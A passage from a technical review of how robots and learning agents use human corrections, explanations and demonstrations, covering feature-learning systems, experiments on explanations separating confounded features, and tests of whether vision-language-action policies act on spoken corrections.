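Both systems work from a list that a developer fixed in advance, with up to six features for QuickLAP's car and 19 numbers for Masked IRL's robot. None of those 19 numbers gives the position of a stack of papers, so no mask would be correct for "stay away from the papers."

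Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, deal with a related problem while still assuming a fixed list. Their robot looks at how much each feature varies across several demonstrations. A person who is watching the mug's tilt will keep it nearly constant, while its distance from the laptop may vary widely, either because the person doesn't care about it or because they were too busy with the tilt. In their model, the probability of a path is

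P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ)

where φᵢ is the feature's total over the path, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. If either θᵢ or βᵢ is zero, the feature has no effect on the path, so indifference and inattention look the same in the data.

When the robot is unsure what the person wants, it says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this prompt than without guidance. However, if the laptop never moves and every path passes it at the same distance, the robot could mistake the low variation for careful attention to that distance.

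ALGAE, a system by Peng and colleagues, starts with a short list of features and adds to it in a loop. The robot plans its best path using the current features, and GPT-4o receives that path, the person's demonstration and a description of the task. GPT-4o names one feature that could explain why the planned path differs from the demonstration, such as distance from the laptop, and writes code to compute it. The system then fits new weights to the demonstrations and plans again, stopping when the planned path is close enough to the demonstrated one.

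In simulation, the researchers hid one feature at a time and then moved the object in question, to check whether the robot had learned the right thing. A score of 1 is the best possible path and 0 is the worst:

| Hidden feature | ALGAE | Language model writes the whole reward | Learning from the raw state | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
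| Height above the table | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Orientation of the cup | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Distance from the person | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

ALGAE was clearly better for the laptop but no better for the person. Language models that had to list all the features in advance tended to include many irrelevant ones, especially in a cluttered room with a real robot.

ALGAE doesn't use any words from the demonstrator. When several features could explain the difference between two paths, it prompts GPT-4o to choose the most likely one. The prompt also includes the detail that the cup is fragile and might slip, which is a strong hint about why someone would keep it low and upright. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the language model's assumptions match what the person wants. They also used the true features to decide when to stop, which a real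 user would have to judge.

A newer system, FLEX, takes its new features from what the person says. In the example from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the correction is "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model first checks whether the existing features cover the sentence, and writes code for a new one if they don't. It then broadens the laptop feature to cover all electronics and removes features it classifies as irrelevant, in this case one about a bowl. The weights still come from demonstrations, because FLEX uses the words only to decide which features matter.

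The FLEX paper argues that adding features isn't enough. On a small grid, ALGAE scored 1.00 when the only problem was a missing feature, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. FLEX scored higher overall. But the person in the example mentioned neither other electronics nor the bowl, so broadening the feature to cover other electronics and deleting the bowl are both guesses. Deletion is riskier if an earlier correction put the bowl on the list.

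Code for a new feature can use only what the robot records, so even FLEX can't turn a hidden cue, such as the heat of a mug, into a feature.

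## Tests of whether explanations separate features that always occur together

The systems that turn a sentence into a relevance mask rely on a language model whose training already covered laptops and spilled coffee, so it is hard to tell how much the sentence contributed and how much the model would have inferred without it. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* by training simulated agents that started with no knowledge of language or people. In the training data, the feature that mattered never occurred on its own.

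### Picking the odd one out

Each agent moves around a small two-dimensional room that contains four objects, and it sees the room as an image. It gets a reward of 1 for stepping onto the object that differs from the others and 0 for stepping onto any other. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that earn rewards.

In training, the odd object differs from the other three in colour, shape and texture all at once, so an agent that notices only one of these features can still earn every reward. In the test, the features come apart. Here is a made-up example:

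| Object | Training room | Test room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red striped triangle (the odd one out) | Red plain square (unique colour) |
| 2 | Blue plain square | Blue plain triangle (unique shape) |
| 3 | Blue plain square | Blue striped square (unique texture) |
| 4 | Blue plain square | Blue plain square (nothing unique) |

The particular colours, shapes and textures change between episodes, so memorising "red" doesn't help. The agent has to look for whatever is unique.

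Some of the agents also had to produce sentences during training. When an agent stood next to an object, it had to describe it. After choosing one, it had to say why the choice was right or wrong, for example that the object was uniquely striped. A program supplied the correct sentences. All the sentences for any one agent mentioned the same feature, and the rewards were the same with or without them. These are averages over three training runs:

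| Feature | Test choices that followed it, after explanations naming it | Test choices that followed it, with no explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 95.5% | 55.4% |
| Shape | 87.5% | 24.2% |
| Texture | 86.2% | 15.4% |

Without explanations, the agents mostly followed colour. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to colour being the easiest of the three features to learn from an image. A learner with confounded data may therefore settle on the feature that is easiest to see. A robot that learns from silent pushes could similarly learn to respond to a bright laptop screen when the person cared about something less conspicuous.

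The sentences overcame this preference, but it's less clear that they had to be reasons. Lampinen and colleagues count a description of a relevant property as an explanation, and the agents in this test learned to produce both descriptions and reasons. In simpler tasks, either kind was enough by itself. "This is a triangle" might have separated the features just as well as "correct because it is the only triangle". If so, a command such as "stay away from the laptop" could do the same for a robot, because it names the feature that matters.

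### Why predicting an explanation helps

The agent's network turns the image into an internal state, a list of numbers that also carries information from earlier moments. One part of the network uses this state to choose an action, and another uses it to produce the sentence. Training minimises the sum of two penalties:

total loss = loss for the task + w × loss for the sentence

The loss for the sentence is the sum of −log P(correct word) over its words, using the natural logarithm. If the correct word is "triangle", the penalty is 0.69 when the agent gives it a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 when the probability is 0.9. The weight w was only about 0.03 in this experiment.

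To predict that an object is uniquely triangular, the agent needs an internal state that represents the objects' shapes and which shape is unique. The part that chooses actions reads the same state, so it can easily use a feature that was hard to extract from the image. The agents learned to predict the sentences well before they mastered the ordinary version of the task, which fits this account. The sentence loss doesn't force the agents to act on shape, but they usually did.

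The agent needs no explanation during the test because it learned to produce explanations rather than read them, and what it learned from them is already in the network. This is useful for a robot that will eventually work alone, because a person would have to explain things only during training.

The researchers also tried giving explanations to the agents as input. This was no better than giving none, and it hurt performance when the agents also had to predict the explanations, probably because they could copy the sentence without learning anything about the objects. Agents can also ignore explanations given as input, but they are penalized for failing to predict them. However, this comparison appears to come from the ordinary tasks, in which the odd object is unique in only one way, so it is weaker evidence about confounded features.

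The content and timing of the sentences mattered too. Sentences drawn at random from every possible episode gave no benefit, so the improvement didn't come just from having more to predict. Sentences about the right room but unrelated to what the agent had just done helped the agent learn the ordinary task, but only slowly, and didn't help in the hardest tasks. Attaching a spoken correction to the wrong few seconds of a robot's log could therefore remove much of its value.

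Other researchers have had less success using explanations as prediction targets. Lampinen and colleagues mention that Hase and Bansal found no improvement in language tasks, and that Tulli and co-authors found none in a simple reinforcement learning problem. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the explanations in the second experiment may not have related to the structure of the task.

### Learning from recorded choices

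A reinforcement learning agent can try things out, but a developer studying past interventions has only the log. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a situation closer to the developer's in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. Their agents learned the odd-one-out game only by imitating the recorded choices of a hand-written program, and didn't act for themselves until the test.

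The features were confounded as before, and the agents again tended to follow whichever one their explanations had named. Lampinen and colleagues describe this as generalising nearly perfectly. The recorded choices don't show which of the three features to follow. If all three are equally likely, that leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of uncertainty, which only the explanations can remove.

This is the best evidence in either paper that words can add something to a fixed log of actions. But the recordings were unusually favorable. The program played almost perfectly, every episode came with explanations, and there were so many episodes that the agents never trained on the same one twice. An intervention log is much smaller and consists largely of moments when something went wrong.

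The 2023 paper also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a text version of the game. The researchers gave it four worked examples in the prompt, in which only two of the three features ever earned the reward, and then tested it on the third. Chinchilla generalised to the third feature only when the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning. Unlike the small agents, it benefited from reading explanations, although it also wrote its own during the test. The advantage of predicting explanations over reading them may therefore apply mainly to agents that learn language from scratch.

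Both papers include tasks in which the feature that earns the reward changes between episodes, so the agent has to discover it. In the first three rounds, the agent can change one object's colour, shape or texture, then see whether choosing the object that is now unique earns a reward. In the 2022 study, agents that had predicted explanations in training succeeded 90.5 percent of the time on the harder version. Agents that had not predicted explanations succeeded 24.6 percent of the time, about as often as if they had chosen among the four objects at random. The explanations had helped the agents learn how to find out which feature mattered without being told.

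### Newer tests with language models and robots

In May 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with a similar structure. It used model spec midtraining, which trains a language model on documents about the values behind its intended behaviour before training it on examples of that behaviour. In a toy test, two models trained on identical examples of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux. One had first trained on documents that explained the preferences in terms of affordability, and the other on documents that explained them in terms of pro-American values.

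The examples fit both explanations, and each model generalised according to the one it had read. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the first model preferred accessible products in areas such as art and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on policy. The result suggests that explanations can still separate confounded features in language models far more capable than the 2022 agents. It also shows that the effect of a reason can extend from remarks about cheese to views on policy. But the models read the reasons in documents written for the purpose, before seeing any examples, whereas a person who corrects a robot usually says one sentence after the robot has started to go wrong.

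*CIVIL* uses human teachers and a real robot arm. In its example of confounding, a coffee cup always stands next to a bowl, so a robot may learn to go beside the bowl and then fail when someone removes the bowl. The system uses the teacher's markers and remarks to filter the robot's camera images, and the robot doesn't need the markers or remarks after training. In the user study, robots trained this way performed better than those trained by demonstration alone when teachers had the same amount of time. This result supports the idea that people can separate features for a robot. It is weaker evidence about words in particular, because the teachers used markers and speech together and gave planned demonstrations.

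Explanations can also improve a language model's general accuracy. In *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), models trained to rate how natural a conversation sounded mostly did better on other datasets when their training included explanations. That improvement could have many causes, so it doesn't show that the explanations separated features that had always occurred together.

### When people teach other people

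Experiments with human learners can show what words add when the listener already knows the language. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) compared telling with showing in two experiments with an online game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a character and collect objects, some of which added a point and others subtracted one. The learner could see each object's colour, shape and fill but not its value. The teacher could see the values too, and after each round either sent chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched.

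The first experiment put 416 participants in pairs and varied how complicated the rule was. In the simplest version, one feature decided an object's value. For example, all triangles might be good. The harder rules depended on combinations of features, such as solid pink shapes and hollow blue ones. After ten rounds, the learners stated the value of each of the eight possible kinds of object.

Chat did better than demonstration overall, and its advantage grew with the complexity of the rule. Sumers and colleagues' regression implies that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with chat as with demonstration for the simplest rule, 2.3 times for the intermediate one and 3.6 times for the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to infer a rule that was too simple. If the teacher collected mostly triangles, a learner might conclude that all triangles were good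 and nothing else was. A robot could oversimplify in the same way if a person pushed it away from a laptop a few times but objected only to full mugs near the laptop.

The second experiment, with 568 participants, hid the colours, shapes and fills from some teachers. These teachers still saw where the good objects were, but they couldn't say "collect the triangles". Many instead referred to locations or to what the learner had just done, such as "first 3 positive". Demonstrations worked about as well as before, but chat worked much less well. Even with the simplest rule, pairs who used chat without a shared view scored lower over the whole game than pairs who used demonstrations.

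An earlier version of the game gives a sense of the size of the effect. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) reported these average scores for 164 pairs in *Show or Tell?*:

| Teaching method | Teacher saw the shapes and colours | Teacher did not |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so the chat messages barely helped when the teacher couldn't see what the learner saw. A person's words help only if they refer to something the learner can pick out, and QuickLAP's drivers had a related problem when they talked about lanes.

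Sumers and colleagues hid features from the teacher, not the learner, so their game didn't test what happens when a teacher says "the handle is cracked" to a robot that can't detect cracks.

*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found a similar result with simulated teachers and learners that developed their own ways of communicating. Demonstrations worked better on easy tasks, and language worked better on hard ones. Language also worked better when teachers weren't very competent.

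A silent intervention may be less informative than a deliberate demonstration. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people who carried out a task on a grid of tiles with people who showed someone how to do it. The people demonstrating the task visited a greater variety of tiles and returned to the same places more often (1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10), in ways that made the rules clearer. Someone who pushes a mug away from a laptop is usually just trying to protect the laptop, so their movement won't contain these hints.

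The comparison between telling and showing may still apply fairly well to interventions, because most teachers in the 2023 game didn't give special demonstrations either. In the second experiment, 75 percent of the demonstrations simply achieved the highest possible score. They were easy for teachers to give but hard for learners to interpret. In 2020, Sumers and colleagues proposed using demonstrations to teach the general behaviour and then words to make specific corrections. A person who pushes a robot while speaking does a rough version of this.

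### From perfect explanations to real ones

The explanations in both of Lampinen's studies were synthetic and always true. Each agent's explanations consistently named one feature and came in every training episode. But a person correcting a robot might mention the laptop once, say "careful" the next time, and then push the arm ten times in silence. Neither study tested a confounded task with rare, vague or inconsistent explanations, so it's unclear how quickly the effect would fade. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents needed many repetitions of similar explanations, while a person can learn from one. A robot policy built on a pretrained language model might need fewer repetitions, but Chinchilla's success in a text game is only indirect evidence for that.

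The experiments also cover only the easiest of the three cases in which a log doesn't show which feature was decisive. The agents could see colour, shape and texture in every image and only had to learn which one to use.

Explanations can separate confounded features even when they name the wrong one. The agents that learned to follow shape and those that learned to follow texture had the same kind of training rooms and the same rewards. If a real person had cared about shape, explanations about texture would have taught the agent to follow texture just as effectively. It would still have earned full rewards in training, and the mistake would have appeared only in the test. A developer can't check an explanation against a log in which the features always occur together, because false explanations fit that log too.

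An imperfect explanation may still be better than none. Suppose the feature that matters is equally likely to be colour, shape or texture, and people name the right one 70 percent of the time. The agents in the 2022 study followed the named feature in about 90 percent of their choices, so they would follow the right one in at least 63 percent, compared with about 32 percent without explanations. On these assumptions, explanations help if people name the right feature more than about 35 percent of the time. But that is an average over many people. An agent learning from someone who always names the same wrong feature would nearly always follow it.

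The reason a person gives for intervening may not be what caused them to intervene. Someone might grab a robot's arm because it suddenly sped up, then look for an explanation and say that the mug it was carrying was too close to a laptop. *CIVIL* acknowledges that some influences are hard to put into words, such as visual cues that people aren't conscious of. People may also simplify on purpose, and Sumers and colleagues suggest that some of their teachers may have given a "good enough" rule in place of a complicated one. Neither paper measured how often people's reasons match what caused them to act. A reason that wasn't the cause can still be a good guide to how the robot should behave if the person really does want mugs kept away from laptops. It is less useful for predicting when they will next intervene, because that depends on what prompts them to act.

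Moving the laptop to the other end of the desk can separate confounded features without any words, and it can also be used to check a stated reason. To find out whether a robot uses such reasons, researchers could record people's pushes in a scene with confounded features, then train three copies of a policy on the same pushes paired with different words. One copy would get the people's own words, another only their commands, and the third reasons that name the wrong feature. Testing all three with the laptop in a new place would show how much the words changed what the robot learned and whether a false reason misled it.

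## Whether current robot policies act on what a correction says

A correction can contain the information that an action-only log lacks and still not change the robot's behavior, because the policy may not act on the words. The simplest way to give a VLA a correction is to add it to the robot's instruction. Several studies from 2026 tested whether the robot's movements then depend on what the words mean.

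VLAs don't reliably follow even the instruction that names the task, so there was already reason to doubt that they would act on a correction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes policies that had learned a task in one scene and then received an instruction about a different object there. They sometimes grasped the new object and sometimes the one from training. With no instruction, they still mostly went for the one from training. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), altered instructions triggered other familiar behaviours, even ones that didn't satisfy the request.

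In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) translated a benchmark's instructions into nine languages. Switching from English to Spanish barely lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on one set of tasks, from 98.4 to 97.8 percent, probably because the scene alone showed which task to do. On a set where several tasks share a scene, the same switch lowered it from 97.9 to 11.2 percent. The instructions also influenced the policy mostly at certain steps. A correction might therefore matter more at some moments than at others, although Dong and colleagues tested only task instructions.

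### Rerunning failures with the correction reversed

Park, Kim and colleagues tested corrections directly in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*. They distinguish what a robot should do ("put the carrot on the plate") from how it should do it ("grasp the carrot by its green end"). Their definition of "how" includes facts about the scene, so it covers some stated reasons, but most of the corrections they tested were commands about movement.

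Five VLAs attempted four simulated pick-and-place tasks. After each failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro received the video and measurements from the simulator, and wrote a correction of one or two sentences. The researchers then reran the episode from the same starting position under different conditions. These are the shares of failures that turned into successes:

| What the policy received on the rerun | Three general VLAs (390 failures) | Two VLAs designed to follow instructions better (294 failures) |
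|---|---|---|
| The original instruction, with a new random seed | 28.2% | 11.2% |
| The instruction and the correction | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| The instruction and the reversed correction | 11.8% | 3.4% |
| The instruction and a sentence without advice | 26.2% | 11.2% |

The seed controls the random variation in the policy's movements, so the first row is the retry baseline. The general VLAs succeeded on a second try in more than a quarter of the cases where they had first failed. The last row pools the results from all the models.

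The policies did worse with corrections than with a plain retry, but that alone doesn't show that they ignored the corrections' content. A policy might have followed the advice but carried it out badly, or the unfamiliar text might have disrupted the policy.

Comparing each correction with a reversed version separates the effect of its content from the effect of adding text. Gemini rewrote each correction to reverse all its advice. One original correction told the robot to move further right and line up with a spoon's handle before closing the gripper. The reversed version told it to move further left and line up with the spoon's bowl after opening the gripper. The two versions have the same form and subject, so they should be about equally disruptive as unfamiliar text. A policy that uses the content should do better with the original than with the reversed version.

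The general VLAs recovered 50 episodes with the real corrections and 46 with the reversed ones. None of the five models showed a significant difference, but four did slightly better with the real corrections, so a weak effect is possible.

The sentence without advice, which only asked the robot to follow its instruction and succeed, did about as well as a retry, so adding text was not harmful in itself. The corrected reruns had kept the original seed, which might have led the policy to repeat its mistake, so they were also run with the new seed. Corrections still recovered only 10.8 percent of failures across the five models, compared with 20.9 percent for a retry.

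Success is a coarse measure, since a policy could follow both the real and the reversed correction and fail both times. So Park and colleagues compared the gripper's paths. The gripper moved further in the stated direction with the real correction than with the reversed one in 53.5 percent of 581 episodes, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. The policies responded slightly to "left" and "right", with 60.6 percent correct, and hardly at all to "up" and "down", with 52.6 percent correct.

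A model wrote the corrections, so some may have been bad advice. The researchers watched 50 randomly chosen failures and judged that 44 of the corrections identified the cause and that the robot could have carried out all 50. Six wrong diagnoses in 50 are too few to explain the results, but the check didn't show that the robot would have succeeded if it had followed the corrections.

The policies also received these corrections before they started moving rather than when the mistake occurred. In a separate test, a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, monitored the robot and gave advice during the task. When it gave advice only after detecting a failure, average success fell by about one percentage point. When it gave an instruction at every check, success fell by about 13 points for the general VLAs and 17 for the other two.

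### One instruction for a whole episode

Park and colleagues suspect the problem lies in the training data. In BridgeData V2, a widely used robot dataset, each episode has a single instruction, which usually names the task. The instruction stays the same while the robot reaches, grasps and carries. A policy can therefore use the words to identify the task and learn everything else from the camera images.

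The failure to follow corrections doesn't seem to come from too little attention to them. Attention measures how strongly a neural network draws on each part of its input. LangForce, one of the two VLAs designed to follow instructions better, gave the correction about as much attention as the original instruction, but its movements still didn't follow the correction.

To test their explanation, the researchers divided 43,771 episodes into segments. GPT-5.4 mini then wrote a sentence for each segment based on existing labels of the robot's movements, such as an instruction to move down over a spoon until the gripper was at the right height. The recorded movements stayed the same. Each VLA trained once with these sentences added and once, as a control, with only the original instructions:

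| Result over the five VLAs | Original instructions only | With a sentence for each segment |
|---|---|---|
| Moved in the stated direction | 52.7% | 84.4% |
| Median distance in that direction between the paths with real and reversed corrections | 0.15 cm | 1.74 cm |
| Failures recovered by a retry | 13.1% | 14.4% |
| Failures recovered with the correction | 5.9% | 12.1% |
| Failures recovered with the reversed correction | 3.8% | 9.6% |

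The policies learned to follow directions, and corrections became much less harmful, but correcting a policy still worked no better than trying again. Park and colleagues suggest that success on these tasks depends largely on the scene and luck. Another possible reason is that "further to the right" doesn't indicate how far to move, which Kwon and colleagues thought was information people contributed.

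The new sentences both changed during the episode and described movement, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. The prompt also barred GPT-5.4 mini from adding concerns such as spilling or breaking unless they appeared in the source material. This kept the sentences faithful to the recordings, but the policies were trained on little of the language people use to give reasons.

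### Tasks in which only the words say what to do

Park and colleagues also built a benchmark, SIMPLER-IN, in which the images don't show what success requires. The figures in the last two columns are the shares of otherwise successful episodes in which the robot did what the words said:

| Task | What the words specify | Original VLAs | Retrained VLAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Which end of a carrot to hold | 54.5% | 35.3% |
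| Place | Which half of a towel to put a spoon on | 52.5% | 44.4% |
| Path | That there is a transparent barrier, and from which side to approach a carrot | 0% | 0% |

In the first two tasks, a policy that ignored the words would be right about half the time. Each percentage comes from only 45 to 66 successful episodes, and none is evidence that the policies followed the words.

The barrier task comes closest to testing whether a policy acts on a stated reason. The instruction mentions a barrier, then tells the robot which way to go. The simulated barrier blocks the gripper but does not appear in the camera images, so only the instruction reveals it. In every successful episode, the gripper passed over the barrier.

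That zero is weaker evidence against the policy than it looks. Part of the barrier is always between the carrot and the plate, so an ordinary path to the plate would fail whichever side was open. A policy that ignored the words would therefore probably score close to zero, not 50 percent. The sentence also combines a fact with a command, so even a good score wouldn't have shown that the policy used the fact.

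The retrained policies did so badly on this benchmark probably because their new training sentences rarely covered such details. About 84 percent of the 272,662 sentences mentioned a direction of movement, but only 0.19 percent mentioned a side to approach from, and only about 11 sentences identified part of an object by its colour.

Two other studies support this explanation. *FineVLA* (2026) describes policies trained on detailed descriptions of how to carry out a task. On a real robot, they followed instructions about approach direction 18 points more often, and instructions about pose 23 points more often, than policies trained on ordinary instructions. *ExecVLA* (2026) also reports that policies comply with such constraints much more reliably after training on them.

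### Teaching a policy to read feedback

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboThink*, found a similar problem in a world action model, a policy that bases its movements on a model of how the scene will change. They pulled a simulated robot's arm off course by adding a hidden error to its motor commands. Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the error by comparing the commanded movements with the actual ones. A template then turned the estimate into feedback such as "Push back moderately to the robot's right and slightly upward."

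When the researchers added this feedback to the untrained policy's instruction, the policy changed its movements in the same way as when they added the opposite feedback. Even a 38-word note with no content lowered success from 96 to 51 percent when there was no error to correct. The 15-word sentence without advice in Park and colleagues' test did almost no harm. The policies and tests were different, so a sentence that is harmless to one policy may not be harmless to another.

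Zhang and colleagues first trained the policy on movements that compensated for the error Opus had estimated. But each situation in this data came with only one piece of feedback, so the policy could learn the movement from the situation and ignore the words. This is another case of confounded features, here the situation and the words.

Counterfactual feedback separates them. The researchers took a recorded situation, replaced the feedback with a description of a different error, and changed the movement that the policy had to learn:

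target movement = planned movement − error described in the feedback

Suppose the plan is to move 0.30 units to the right. If the feedback is that the arm drifts 0.10 to the left, the target is 0.40 to the right. If the feedback is that it drifts 0.10 to the right, the target is 0.20 to the right. The images are identical in both cases, so the policy can find the right movement only from the words.

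| Version of the policy | Success, same error in every episode | Success, different error in each episode |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without feedback | 9% | 42% |
| Untrained, with feedback in its instruction | 0% | 16% |
| Trained, with feedback going only to the part that produces movements | 22% | 53% |
| Also with markers separating feedback from instruction | 47% | 56% |
| Also with counterfactual feedback | 82% | 80% |
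| The same, with eight times as many training episodes | 87% | 84% |

The fully trained policy reversed its adjustment when the feedback was reversed. But when the feedback also went to the part of the network that models the scene, the trained policy did no better than the untrained one did without feedback.

The policy learned a narrow kind of language, though. It received only the template's version of Opus's sentences, although the test phrases differed from the training phrases. In a version for a two-armed robot, the policy followed feedback much more closely when the text named a joint by function, such as "elbow", than when it used a number, such as "left joint 3". The template also had a line for the cause, but in one published example the only cause given is that something keeps biasing every command. These results don't show whether the policy can use a reason.

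A policy may also fail when a correction changes the target partway through a task. If someone says "the milk, not the butter" after the robot has started, the policy may be able to fetch the milk from the robot's starting position but not from halfway through the wrong task. Zhang and colleagues had the robot retrace its movements before following the new instruction. This raised the success rate from 71 to 100 percent when the object changed and from 7 to 91 percent when the whole task changed. A robot that seems to ignore a correction may therefore be in a position its training didn't cover.

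### Finding sentences that work, and knowing when to stay silent

In their search for sentences that help a frozen VLA, described in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy score each sequence of sentences by its improvement:

Δ = success rate with the new sentences − success rate with the original instruction

In simulation, GPT-5.4 writes 16 variants of a set of step-by-step instructions. The robot tries each variant 25 times, then the best eight another 75 times each. The variants are supposed to mean the same thing, so this search is useful only because vision-language-action models (VLAs) respond to differences in wording that wouldn't matter to a person.

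When a VLA called MolmoAct2 controlled a real arm, a second model trained on the successful sentences raised its success at sorting cubes from 40 to 77 percent in 30 trials. In a demonstration with another VLA, a person took a green cube back out of a blue bin. The robot put the cube in the wrong bin when given the original instruction, but recovered when given the new sentence "Put the green block in the blue bin." An unchanged VLA can therefore act on some new sentences, at least when they name an object and a destination, as ordinary instructions do.

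New sentences can also lower success, so the system predicts Δ from the first camera image and the instruction, and uses new sentences only if the prediction reaches a threshold. It sets the threshold by conformal prediction, a method that uses earlier cases to limit the rate of a particular error. For example, suppose new sentences lowered success in 20 earlier cases, and the system may use them in at most 10 percent of such cases. The threshold is then the second-highest of the 20 predictions. A new harmful case of the same kind has at most a 2 in 21 chance, or about 9.5 percent, of reaching it.

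With this threshold, the share of harmful cases in which the system spoke fell from 38.92 to 9.31 percent in simulation, and from 61.11 to 2.22 percent on the real arm. The share of cases where speaking helped and the system spoke fell only slightly in simulation, from 70.18 to 67.77 percent. Overall success was 75.96 percent, compared with 70.93 percent when the system always spoke.

The limit on harm holds only if new situations resemble the earlier cases. The system also decides at the start of an episode whether to speak, so it can't reconsider if something goes wrong halfway through.

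Jeong and colleagues apply this filter to sentences that their system generates. It would work poorly on people's corrections. If "stay away from the laptop" made the robot fail more often, the filter would suppress that correction, even though the person still wanted the robot to stay away.

### Why some robots do obey corrections

YAY Robot, RT-H and π0.7 generally act on what people tell them, and their developers trained them on commands of that kind. The studies differ in three ways at once:

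| Policy | Source of the words | Wording | Trained on such words? | Effect on movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAY Robot, RT-H and π0.7 | A person | Mostly short commands like those in training | Yes | Generally as requested |
| Park and colleagues' original VLAs | Gemini | Free, one or two sentences | No | Close to chance |
| Park and colleagues' retrained VLAs | Gemini | Free, one or two sentences | Yes for directions, rarely for parts of objects | Usually right for directions, not for parts of objects |
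| RoboThink before training | Opus, through a template | Fixed | No | The same for opposite feedback |
| RoboThink after training | Opus, through a template | Fixed, with new phrases in the test | Yes | Reversed by opposite feedback |

Comparing the first two rows can't show which of the three differences mattered. The comparisons within each study are more useful, because the speaker and style of wording stayed the same while the policy's training changed. The policies began to follow directions after that change, so the lack of a human speaker wasn't what had stopped them. Policies could also learn to follow free wording, at least for simple directions. Fixed wording wasn't enough by itself, since RoboThink's policy failed to use it before training.

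It is still unclear how much a human speaker would help. People might describe failures better than Gemini, but neither study tested a policy on both human corrections and their reversals. CorrectVLA doesn't answer this, because it adds the correction directly to the robot's movements, so the policy never has to interpret the words.

A policy that has trouble following "by the green end" will probably do no better with "the mug has no lid", which doesn't even name an action. A language model could first turn the reason into a command. In Zhang and colleagues' system, Opus rewrites indirect requests such as "The stove needs to be on now" as "turn on the stove", which helped raise success on reworded requests from 51 to 73 percent. The same step could turn the remark about the lid into "go around the laptop", a command the robot might follow.

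## What correction language leaves ambiguous

A robot can follow every word of a correction and still do the wrong thing, because most corrections have more than one reasonable meaning. People often resolve the ambiguity without noticing, using the scene and what has just happened. A robot needs an explicit method for this, and a developer who reads the log months later may have only the words.

### Which part was wrong

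A robot is quickly lowering a blue cup onto the top shelf when the person watching says "no". The word could reject several things:

| What "no" rejects | What the person would have accepted |
|---|---|
| The object | The red cup on the top shelf |
| The place | The blue cup on the lower shelf |
| The manner | The blue cup on the top shelf, more slowly |
| The whole plan | Leaving the cups in the dishwasher, because they are still dirty |

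A robot learns very little from a correction if it only avoids repeating the exact movement, since it may do almost the same thing next time. *Interactive task learning via embodied corrective feedback* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2020) measured how much a fuller sentence helps. A simulated agent stacks ten coloured blocks into one to three towers. It knows that every block has to go in a tower, but not the other rules. It sees colours as numbers and has no words for them. A simulated teacher speaks up as soon as the agent makes a move that it will have to undo.

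One of the teacher's sentences is "No, red blocks should be on blue blocks." This could mean that every red block must sit on a blue one, or that every blue block must have a red one on top. Under the first rule a spare blue block can go anywhere, and under the second a spare red block can. The agent can narrow this down from its last move, because the teacher would say the sentence only if that move broke one of the rules:

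| The agent's last move | "Every red block sits on a blue one" | "Every blue block has a red one on top" |
|---|---|---|
| Red block onto yellow | Broken | Broken only if too few red blocks remain for the blue ones |
| Yellow block onto blue | Broken only if too few blue blocks remain for the red ones | Broken |
| Green block onto yellow | Not broken | Not broken |

The teacher also points at the tower if it breaks a rule, or at a leftover block that no longer has anywhere to go. If the teacher points at the tower and the agent knows that it has just put red on yellow, the first rule must be the right one. If the agent already knows the rule but not the colours, it can work out the colours instead.

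At the start the agent knows neither the rule nor the colours, so it asks a yes-or-no question that settles both, such as "is the block I just placed red?" If the teacher has pointed at the tower, "yes" means that the first rule applies and the block underneath isn't blue. "No" means that the second rule applies and the block underneath is blue. *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections*, by Appelgren and Lascarides, describes the 2019 version of the task, in which the agent could already ask such questions.

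It is hard to learn new words from corrections. When an instruction mentions a blue block, there is normally one in view, but when someone says "that should be a blue block", the block they are referring to is not blue. A system that paired the words of the correction with that block would learn "blue" as the name of the wrong color.

The researchers gave each agent 50 problems under the same rules and counted how often the teacher had to correct it. These are averages over 50 sets of rules:

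| Rules to discover | Agent that forgets corrections after each problem | Agent that learns from "no" and pointing | Agent that uses the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One about which colour goes on which, one limiting a colour | 200.4 | 75.1 | 15.1 |
| Two about which colour goes on which | 241.8 | 100.0 | 25.7 |
| Three about which colour goes on which | 288 | 126 | 38 |

The full sentence reduced the number of corrections by 70 to 80 percent compared with "no" and pointing, even though the sentence was ambiguous and its colour words were new to the agent. But the conditions were favourable. The teacher used a few fixed sentences and was never wrong or late, and the agent knew in advance what forms a rule could take. A person who says "no" to a household robot could mean something nobody listed in advance. A later paper by the same researchers, *Symbol Grounding and Task Learning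 from Imperfect Corrections* (2021), dropped the assumption of a perfect teacher, and the agent still learned its task despite the teacher's mistakes.

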